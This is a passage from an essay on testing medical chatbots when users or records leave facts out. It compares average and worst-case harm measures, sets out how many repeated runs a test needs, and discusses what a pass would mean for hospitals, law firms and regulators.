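| Harm of the worst reply | 100 | 1 |

The hold rate favours A, and both measures of harm favour B. The totals still treat every omission as equally likely, which a better calculation would not do:

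expected harm = sum over all sentences of (share of users who leave it out × chance of a bad reply without it × harm of that reply)

Suppose 1,000 users have this infection and allergy. If 30 leave out the allergy, model A causes 30 × 100 = 3,000 points of harm. If 100 users leave out each of the four sentences that B needs, B causes 4 × 100 × 1 = 400 points. A would cause less harm than B only if fewer than four users in 1,000 left out the allergy. Clinicians can debate the harm points, and they should set them before seeing the results. The omission rates have to come from observing users, and none of the studies above measured them sentence by sentence.

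Reporting the worst case avoids the need for omission rates, but the worst result tends to get worse as the tester tries more variants. The conversations studied by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella show how much overall and worst-case summaries can differ. The median safety score was 6 out of 7 in all four countries, and between 21 and 26 per cent of conversations were high-risk, yet 52 to 62 per cent of users had at least one high-risk conversation. Part of this difference arises because each additional conversation gives a user another chance of having a high-risk one. If every conversation had an independent one-in-five chance of being high-risk, someone with four conversations would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one.

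A pass on the allergy variant needs repeated runs as much as a failure does. If the model recommended amoxicillin in 10 per cent of runs, five runs would miss the problem 59 per cent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 59 runs without a failure. Ruling out 1 per cent takes 299. Doing 299 runs for every sentence would be too many, but it is feasible for a short list of facts whose omission could kill someone, such as allergies, pregnancy and current medicines. Grading would also be quick, because the assessor only has to check whether the reply recommends the dangerous drug without asking first.

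### Accidents and attacks

The right summary also depends on who decides what to leave out. If users forget things at random, model A fails on one omission in 20, but someone who wanted it to fail would remove the allergy sentence every time. In Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* (2024), one model repeatedly rewrote exam questions to mislead another without changing the right answer, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87 to 62 per cent after four attempts. A hold rate doesn't show how badly a model can do against a determined opponent, because it averages over deletions that nobody chose for their effect.

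Patients fall between these extremes. They aren't trying to cause a mistake, but their omissions aren't random, because they lack the training to know which facts matter. Some also hold information back on purpose, as one participant in the Oxford trial seems to have done to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later. An average over all sentences may therefore overstate a model's robustness even when nobody intends harm.

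### What an organisation could infer from a pass

What a pass means for a hospital depends on where the model gets its information. Deleting sentences imitates a gap in a medical record better than it imitates a forgetful patient, because a model that reads records receives formal text and may have nobody to ask. Such gaps are common. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* cites several studies that found a persistent difference between what patients report and what physicians write down. In *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent*, clinicians who assessed a chatbot connected to hospital records warned of missing data, manual errors and confusing abbreviations.

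Even if a model passes the test on exam questions, a hospital would still know little about how it handles the hospital's own records, where a whole medication list may be absent or an entry may be wrong. The hospital could run the test on anonymised copies of those records, removing the entries that its staff most often find missing. For a chatbot that talks to patients, the hospital would also need to observe patients using it.

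A law firm can't rely on a medical result, because a model that identifies the relevant symptoms may still miss the facts that decide a legal case. Even a pass on legal questions would mainly show that the model handles accidental omissions. For example, a client filing for bankruptcy may not mention a move from another state because it seems unrelated to the debts, although the earlier address can determine which state's law applies. An opposing party has a motive to leave out whatever would damage its case, so for its documents the model's worst result across the variants is more informative than its average. The firm should also check whether the model flags a missing date or clause, since a lawyer can usually request it.

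A regulator could use the test to screen out models whose medical advice changes when a trivial sentence is removed, if the failures exceed the noise floor. But a pass wouldn't show that the public would be safe. Bean and colleagues compared how well people did when using the models with the models' own scores on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators consider testing with human users before any deployment in healthcare.

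A pass also applies only to the version tested. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, but fell with GPT-5.2 in two of them. They couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from changes in how people used it over time. Even so, a regulator would have little reason to assume that a newer model would get the same result as the one before it, and could require the developer to repeat the test after each update.
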